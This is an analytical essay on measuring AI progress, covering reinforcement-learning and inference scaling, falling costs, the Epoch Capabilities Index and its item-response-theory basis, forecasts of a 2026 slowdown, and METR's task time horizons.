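On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens, and the score rose by an average of roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase. To get the same gain again, a company would have to pay ten times as much per question, and the score cannot go above 100%.

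The split mostly separates the gains by who pays for them and when. As Ord acknowledges, a model without RL training cannot make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so RL was also necessary for the gains in the third column. The data come from one pair of models at one company. Ord says a more important test would compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of extra RL from everything else that changed between releases.

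Ord's other main argument is that RL itself scales badly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the RL compute. If that relationship holds generally, RL compute has to increase by the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain. Companies could make such large increases at first because they had started with very little RL.

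Weak feedback helps explain why RL scales poorly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites Ord's estimate that RL might be only a millionth as compute-efficient as pretraining. A model in pretraining gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write 30,000 tokens before getting a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average result carries 0.08 bits.

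Counting bits doesn't measure how useful they are, though. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is unrelated to solving competition problems, whereas every verdict in DeepSeek's run was relevant. That run more than quadrupled the model's AIME score for a small fraction of what the base model cost to train. Ord's argument is much stronger as a warning about the next thousandfold increase in RL than as an account of how much the early increases helped.

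### The falling price of a given ability

If longer answers were the main source of progress, better models would keep getting more expensive to use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a human would charge for the same task. A model doing a ten-hour job instead of a one-hour job will probably use about ten times the compute, but a person would also need ten times the hours. Under this approach, inference scaling is only the part of a gain that comes from spending a larger fraction of what the human would charge.

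The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price per token of models matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond was falling about 40-fold a year. Reasoning models write more tokens, so the price of a solved task is a better measure. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of o3 scored about 88% at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, a nearly 400-fold reduction.

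More recent comparisons show a similar but less dramatic pattern. According to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Willison, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on a coding index at less than half the cost per task. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations.

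More reasoning sometimes costs less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs at six levels of reasoning effort for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which come without stated rules or goals. Under the organisation's standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with no reasoning, and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest setting. Presumably the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned first.

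Companies can also transfer reasoning ability from a large model to smaller ones that take less compute to run. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models to imitate them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with RL solved 47.0%.

So Ord is right that the first model to reach a new level may need a very large amount of inference compute. His argument would imply a lasting plateau only if the cost of reaching that level stayed high, but on these tests it fell.

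### The forecast of a slowdown in 2026

Ord's analyses led some people to expect that progress would soon slow. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Increasing RL compute tenfold adds 9% to total training compute. Another tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to almost 11 times. If each step yields a similar gain, the first two require relatively little extra compute for that gain, but the third requires far more.

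*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, applied this reasoning to the length of programming tasks that models complete successfully half the time. That length had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months on METR's older estimate. The essay's best guess was that the pace would start to slow in 2026, once RL took up a sizable share of compute, and return to the 7-month rate in 2027. Models would keep their gains, so after two years of faster doubling they could do tasks about ten times as long as they could have on the slower trend. The essay also allowed that AI tools might speed up research enough to make progress even faster.

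The slowdown had some early support. A commenter on the essay pointed out that progress after o3 seemed to have returned to its earlier slope when measured at 80% reliability rather than 50%. Others replied that they would need a few more models to tell.

The expected slowdown had not appeared in Epoch's index by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, and Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of 12 points in nine and a half months, or about 15 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch measured after the first reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro's score is uncertain by several points, so the true pace could be from about 10 to 18 points a year.

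The measure the essay used has become harder to interpret. Early in 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that progress had already made it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The employee guessed that by then agents would succeed half the time on tasks over 100 hours long, and METR's evaluators might struggle to build tasks long enough to check this.

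The forecast could have been right about RL and still wrong about the overall pace, because companies had other ways to improve their models. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's base models were improving quickly again by then. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's jump may have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. But Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far below outside estimates. If so, better methods produced much of the improvement that forecasters had attributed to more chips.

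In January 2026, Wiblin said he was not confident in the case for a slowdown. He said companies scale up one thing until the returns fall, then find something else to scale. There is no guarantee that they will find another, and the larger constraint may still be ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines past trends with OpenAI's spending projections. In its illustrative scenario, models that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 because compute grows more slowly.

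### Whether the gains reach beyond checkable tasks

When reasoning models arrived, many people hoped that training them on mathematics and code would make them better at everything. Wiblin says that this had mostly not happened by late 2025, when models were much better at logic but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. He attributes the improvement in agents around the start of 2026 to direct training on such work, not to transfer from mathematics. The question since then has been how far models' abilities extend beyond what their makers trained them on. It applies separately to unfamiliar tasks that are easy to score, such as playing a new game, and to familiar tasks that are hard to score, such as writing an article.

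Models have recently improved a great deal at unfamiliar games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which a model plays part of an obscure card-based board game ten times, keeping notes as it goes. The score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the model reaches in the better of its last two games.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three frontier models showed no improvement over 30 games. They were bad at basic tactics. In the game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play about 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

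That conclusion held for about two months, until GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026). The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it so that the benchmark would measure more than one trick. Frontier models now score above the median human on average in Epoch's test and occasionally match the best human.

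A high score could come from skill the model already had, so Epoch also compares runs of ten games with runs of two. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved almost as much as people did. The human comparison is rough because only 13 participants finished, and Epoch measured their progress from their own first two games, which they knew would not count. That baseline probably overstates how much the humans improved, if it skews the comparison at all.

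Models have improved just as fast at other games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models that could barely win this strategy game a few months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% under the standard harness. At its highest reasoning setting, it also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their advantage in using fewer actions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a current best score of 100%, by GPT-6.2 Astra with a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning between moves. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning entry in this year's contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% last year. That result is weaker evidence about frontier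 models, because contest entries are specialised systems that run offline.

These results are strong evidence that models can do things they have not practised. But ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, and every game here gives a score that a company could use for RL. A model could succeed at them without being able to judge whether a paragraph is clear or an argument is worth making.

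Epoch has tested models on that kind of work using its own staff's tasks. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 assignments, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" to whether AI could do the jobs. Hong (2026) again tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title topped the ECI at the time.

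The tasks come from a single research organisation, and a model can improve a lot without reaching a pass mark set at the level of an employee. A model whose drafts went from useless to nearly publishable would fail both times. The two rounds were also only about a month apart, which is too short to show whether models are getting closer to passing.

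## Combining benchmarks into one index of capability

If models keep improving, their scores on any test marked as a percentage will eventually level off as they approach the maximum. Many claims of a plateau begin with a chart of one such benchmark. Exam designers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and their solution, item response theory, estimates ability separately from the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI uses a version of it to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

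### Why a flat score need not mean flat ability

Item response theory predicts a score from the ability of the person or model and two properties of the test:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the expected share of correct answers, θ is the model's ability and b is the test's difficulty. The slope, a, is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to get 50%.

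With a = 1 and b = 0, equal steps in ability produce very unequal steps in the score:

| Ability (θ) | Score | Gain from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 7.2 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 15.0 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 15.0 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

If models steadily gained one unit of ability a year, their scores on this benchmark would rise faster and faster, then slow down, then almost stop rising. Scores on a steeper test go through these stages more quickly. With a = 2, a gain of two units is enough to raise the score from 50% to 98%.

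A flat score is therefore weak evidence of a stall near the top of a benchmark's range and much stronger evidence in the middle. If the best score stayed for a year at 50%, where a unit of ability is worth 23 points, models would very probably have stopped improving at that kind of task. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models pass through the middle so quickly that no single benchmark can show a long-run trend.

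### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

The solution is to link benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Suppose all slopes are 1 and the first benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88%, which puts its ability at 2. B also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 4. A and C have no benchmark in common, but C is four units ahead and would be expected to score 98% on the first benchmark, where A scored 50%.

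In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues had results for about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks, but most pairs of model and benchmark had no score. A computer adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, so nobody has to judge by hand which benchmarks are hard.

The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores a model only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch refits everything together, so each new result can slightly change the scores of older models.

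The index depends on the quality of the benchmark results that go into it. Companies may publish only their best scores, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These extra results do not help if a company has trained a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

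Anthropic's AECI works in the same way. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, explains that Anthropic combines internal and external benchmarks and can estimate a model's score from whichever ones the model has been tested on. The internal benchmarks may be harder for competitors to train towards, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

A single number also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee gave it 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. The older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 on software engineering but trailed Astra overall, 164 to 166. An index with more software tests could have reversed the order.

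Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new version gives better-founded error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Mantell and Stewart report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models 53 on its own Intelligence Index. (Astra was six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, which conflicts with the tie at 61 that Willison reported; the firm may have rescaled its index in between.) The 99% probability is conditional on Epoch's benchmarks and formula, so it excludes uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks.

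### The evidence that progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI first tested for a change of pace with data on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It took the 17 that had set a new record and fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% confidence interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). In 90% of random resamplings of the data, two lines did better than one on a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity. The oldest scores are the least reliable, and Epoch AI advises caution with any from before 2023.

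Reasoning models, the usual explanation for the bend, could still explain it even though OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024 and the confidence interval for the bend ends in August. The method forces the two lines to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the closest fit would put the bend before the jump.

Epoch AI removed that constraint in September 2026 by fitting separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning, starting from GPT-4. The line for reasoning models rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others, and was already nearly 5 points higher in September 2024. The slower slope is probably a little too low, because GPT-4 was about three points above its line and starting from an unusually good model makes a trend look flatter.

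Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, so the harder test is whether they predict better. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves:

| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for models with and without reasoning |
| Line with an optional bend | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
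| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Pace keeps rising, as a power of time |
| Exponential | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Ability becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. A curve that had only fit chance variation in the earlier data would predict the new data badly. For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error of its predictions for the following six months. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

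Epoch ran this comparison on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly accelerated since 2023, and the reasoning split predicted best overall. The rising number of releases could have produced this result, since more releases mean more chances for a lucky score to set a record. To check, Epoch repeated the analysis using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and again with the records smoothed over time. It reached the same conclusions both times.

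Several curves in which progress keeps accelerating did almost as well as the reasoning split. The reasoning split implies that progress sped up once and will now continue steadily, while the hyperbola, one of the accelerating curves, implies that it will grow without limit within a few years. The data favoured a past acceleration but did not show whether it was still going on. Epoch also drew up its list of curves knowing that reasoning models had changed the field, and cross-validation cannot correct for that hindsight.

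WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Each task asks the model to write a program that learns from unfamiliar data, and the score depends on the program's accuracy. Epoch first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible. If guessing gives 25% and the highest attainable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. Epoch suggests that companies' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

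The three measures that accelerated all lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to verify. The three results are also not independent, because the mathematics benchmarks count towards the ECI. Together they are good evidence that progress accelerated on technical work that can be checked, but much weaker evidence that AI progress accelerated in general.

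### The latest scores

Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The expected record for that date was about 168 on Epoch's September trend line, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend line.

Part of the gap may come from changes in the index. Astra's score went from 166 in September to 169 in November, although the new method moved the scores of models better than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. If the whole trend line rose as much as Astra's score did, Fable 5.2 would be about three points above it, which is unremarkable. Mantell and Stewart call the score notable but stress that it is only one data point. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Real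 releases are messier than simulated ones, but an acceleration of that size should be visible by the spring of 2027.

Saturation can also distort scores at the top of the scale. On a logistic curve, a perfect score implies infinite ability, so statisticians have to treat 100% as slightly lower. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, treating it as 99% puts the model's ability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies this choice as a weakness of the new version of the index. The choice will matter more as frontier models get perfect scores on more of the tests.

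### The year when nothing beat GPT-4

According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024, scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. The next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

On this index, people who said in early 2024 that frontier models had stopped improving were right. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's main update in that period, scored 126.0, no higher than GPT-4. The update did bring progress on price, since developers paid a third to a half as much for it.

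The rest of the industry was improving quickly, however. Anthropic's score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later. OpenAI was so far ahead that its competitors needed a year to catch up, and for most of that time their progress did not raise the highest score, so a measure of the frontier alone would have missed it.

The record stalled for about twelve months, but a forecast that the stall would continue would have failed within months. The record rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by almost 13 more by the end of that year.

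### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. The launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew older models, then had to restore GPT-4o to paying customers after they protested. The software that decided when GPT-5 should reason at length broke down for part of the first day, which Altman said made the model seem much less intelligent. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. According to Wiblin, the story that took hold, particularly among journalists and academics, was that GPT-5 was a massive failure that showed progress had more or less stopped.

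GPT-5's score of 150.0 was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which gives 150.1 for that date. (Epoch fitted the line later, with GPT-5 among the data.) It was still only 2.5 points above the previous record. The explanation is in the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Date | New record on the ECI | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
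| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | +0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (update) | 127.6 | +1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | +1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | +1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | +6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | +6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | +2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | +2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | +0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +2.5 |

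The total gain was 23.8 points in 29 months, spread over ten steps. If capability rose at a constant 14 points a year, one release a year would show a gain of 14 points each time, while a new record every month would show an average gain of only 1.2 points. A gain that small is well within the error of a single score, since the 90% interval for o3 covers about three points. More frequent releases can therefore make each launch look disappointing even when the pace of progress hasn't changed.

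GPT-3 is too old for the index, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 can't be compared directly with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, scored 104.6 in Epoch's extended data. GPT-4 scored about 21 points higher than InstructGPT, and GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4. The 21-point gap is very uncertain, since InstructGPT's true score could be anywhere from 80 to 112.

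METR's estimates of task length are a useful check. They are 9 seconds for a model from the GPT-3 era, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. Task length therefore rose 36-fold in the first generation and 26-fold in the second, or 45-fold in the second using METR's more recent estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. On both measures the two generations brought broadly similar gains, and the second took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first.

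The number of models in between differed. In Epoch's extended data, GPT-4 scored 7 points higher than GPT-3.5, the model family behind OpenAI's original ChatGPT. That gap was nearly three times GPT-5's margin over the previous record.

Some people who tried GPT-5 had not used those intermediate models, though. Someone who had used only GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT should in principle have seen a jump of about 21 points. But Epoch's score of 150 is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and ChatGPT answered many questions with much less reasoning or none. Some users were probably right that they saw little improvement, because they were using GPT-5 with less reasoning than the setting used for the index.

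### How forecasters changed their minds

The mood among forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) changed far more than the index did. Reasoning models caused great excitement at the start of 2025. Sam Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. At that time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031. Wiblin reports that by January 2026 they expected it in November 2033.

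Benchmark results do not explain that delay, since the ECI record rose by 5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 15 a year. Wiblin attributes the delay partly to the poor transfer of skills from mathematics and code to other work, and to the cost of long reasoning. Forecasters also saw models becoming more impressive much faster than they became useful. Part of the delay came from better forecasting methods rather than news. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, did not account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Correcting this pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years.

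Opinion was already shifting again when Wiblin recorded his account in January 2026, because many people thought Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding tool Claude Code had overcome much of the weakness at independent work. The METR employee also raised their forecast of task length to over 100 hours early that year. Experts' timelines lengthened and then shortened while the ECI rose at a fairly steady pace, so a shift in expert opinion is poor evidence that progress has stalled or sped up.

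### Claude Mythos Preview and the return to trend

Anthropic's models seemed to depart from their earlier trend in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above the line through the company's previous models. That line had been rising 15 to 16 points a year, so Mythos Preview was four to five months ahead of the trend.

One model provides little evidence about the rate of progress, and Anthropic's estimates varied widely with the starting point. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast when it started its new trend line at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 4.3 times as fast when it started at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A jump of 5.8 points adds about 35 points a year to a slope measured over two months, but only 5.8 to a slope measured over a year.

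Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller and cheaper range of models, and Anthropic still had Mythos Preview, so this did not mean that progress had reversed. But the jump had not yet spread to the models most customers used. On Epoch's public index, Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, one point more than Opus 4.6 had scored ten weeks earlier.

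There was hardly any jump across the industry as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in the same month, 1.6 points above Epoch's trend. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. It scored 162.5, 0.5 points above the trend for its release day.

These figures fit nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic's own acceleration came in late 2025. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. nostalgebraist suspects this happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than other labs. Many others credit AI coding tools with speeding up the company's research. The index cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce a faster rise at about the same time.

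### Whether a point always means the same thing

Claims about acceleration assume that a point at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the top. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics object that nothing in the data establishes this. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made the same complaint about mental tests, whose designers assume the trait they measure comes in equal units.

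The objection has a precise mathematical form. Define a new measure of ability, φ = e^θ, and a new measure of difficulty, B = e^b. The formula from the start of this section then becomes:

P = φ^a / (φ^a + B^a)

This version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so test results can't be used to choose between the two. But when θ rises steadily from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, φ rises from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so the same progress looks steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. Other changes of scale would make it appear to slow down. The units of θ are treated as equal only because of the convention of using a logistic curve.

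Epoch can reply that the change in 2024 was fairly abrupt. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it cannot easily produce a sharp break just when companies introduced a new kind of training. The choice of scale could explain the break only if the scale had a kink at about the level models had reached in 2024.

The break in the index may come partly from a change in the benchmarks. Researchers introduced many new ones around that time, and most tested mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If these benchmarks also had steeper slopes, meaning that scores rose more for the same gain in ability, scores would have risen faster even if ability did not. The fitting procedure is meant to correct for this by adjusting the slopes. But such procedures usually penalise extreme slopes to keep the estimates stable, so they may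 attribute some of the extra rise in scores to ability. WeirdML V2, which used the same tasks throughout, showed no break. This is consistent with the explanation, but there is too little early data to confirm it. A better test would use a fixed set of tasks that GPT-4 could sometimes do and Claude Fable 5.2 still sometimes fails.

Some comparisons of speed hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from a score of 150.0, with GPT-5, to 161.7, with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic started from the same score with Claude Opus 4.5 and passed 161.7 in six and a half months. Anthropic was therefore faster on any such scale, although following a competitor may have made its progress easier. This kind of comparison cannot show that the frontier itself accelerated, because the frontier passes each level only once.

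The objection weakens the evidence against a stall much less, because that evidence depends on the order of the scores and not on equal units. In Epoch's data, thirteen models set a record for reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. Many of the individual steps were within the margin of error, but the 90% interval for the first model, o1-mini, ends at 138, and the interval for the last, Claude Fable 5, begins at 159. A different scale could change the size of that gap but could not put the two models level. Judging how much the gap matters requires a unit with a meaning outside the index, such as hours of human work.

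## Task length: METR's time horizon and its limits

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates has probably become the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people repost the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart covers only software tasks.

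### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds or minutes. Among the longer ones, according to The Decoder, training a classifier takes about 45 minutes and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading inputs about four hours.

METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

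Each model gets six runs at every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, but with human time in place of an unknown difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The model's ability determines α, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

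Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. The curve predicts a 77% success rate on one-hour tasks, 35% on eight-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. The predicted rate is 80% at about 48 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon.

### What the number does not mean

A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The hours also have to form one connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

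A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

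A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegating work. A January 2026 note by one of the method's main authors points out that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more (METR, 2026). Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

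### Results on the current suite

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks:

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
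| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours, later corrected to about 12 | 6 to 98 hours before the correction |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Since 2019, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so this trend uses older estimates for those models. For models since 2023, the doubling time is about 131 days, or 6.9-fold growth a year. The 95% interval is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold growth a year.

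The early plateau also appears in METR's time horizons. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and its horizon was longer by less than the error in either estimate. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon about 12 times as long as GPT-4o's. Epoch AI also found, by comparing curves, that the trend had sped up.

### The 80% horizon

METR reports that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, although the 80% horizons are much shorter. On the original suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days later, had a longer 50% horizon, at 4.8 hours, but a shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes. A sceptic could fairly ask whether models were sometimes succeeding at longer tasks without becoming more reliable.

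The apparent slowdown in the 80% horizon after o3 is weak evidence of a real one, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. When a model starts solving more of the very long tasks, the whole curve can become flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model has not got worse at anything. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with the same slope, β, for every model predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. In that version the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate.

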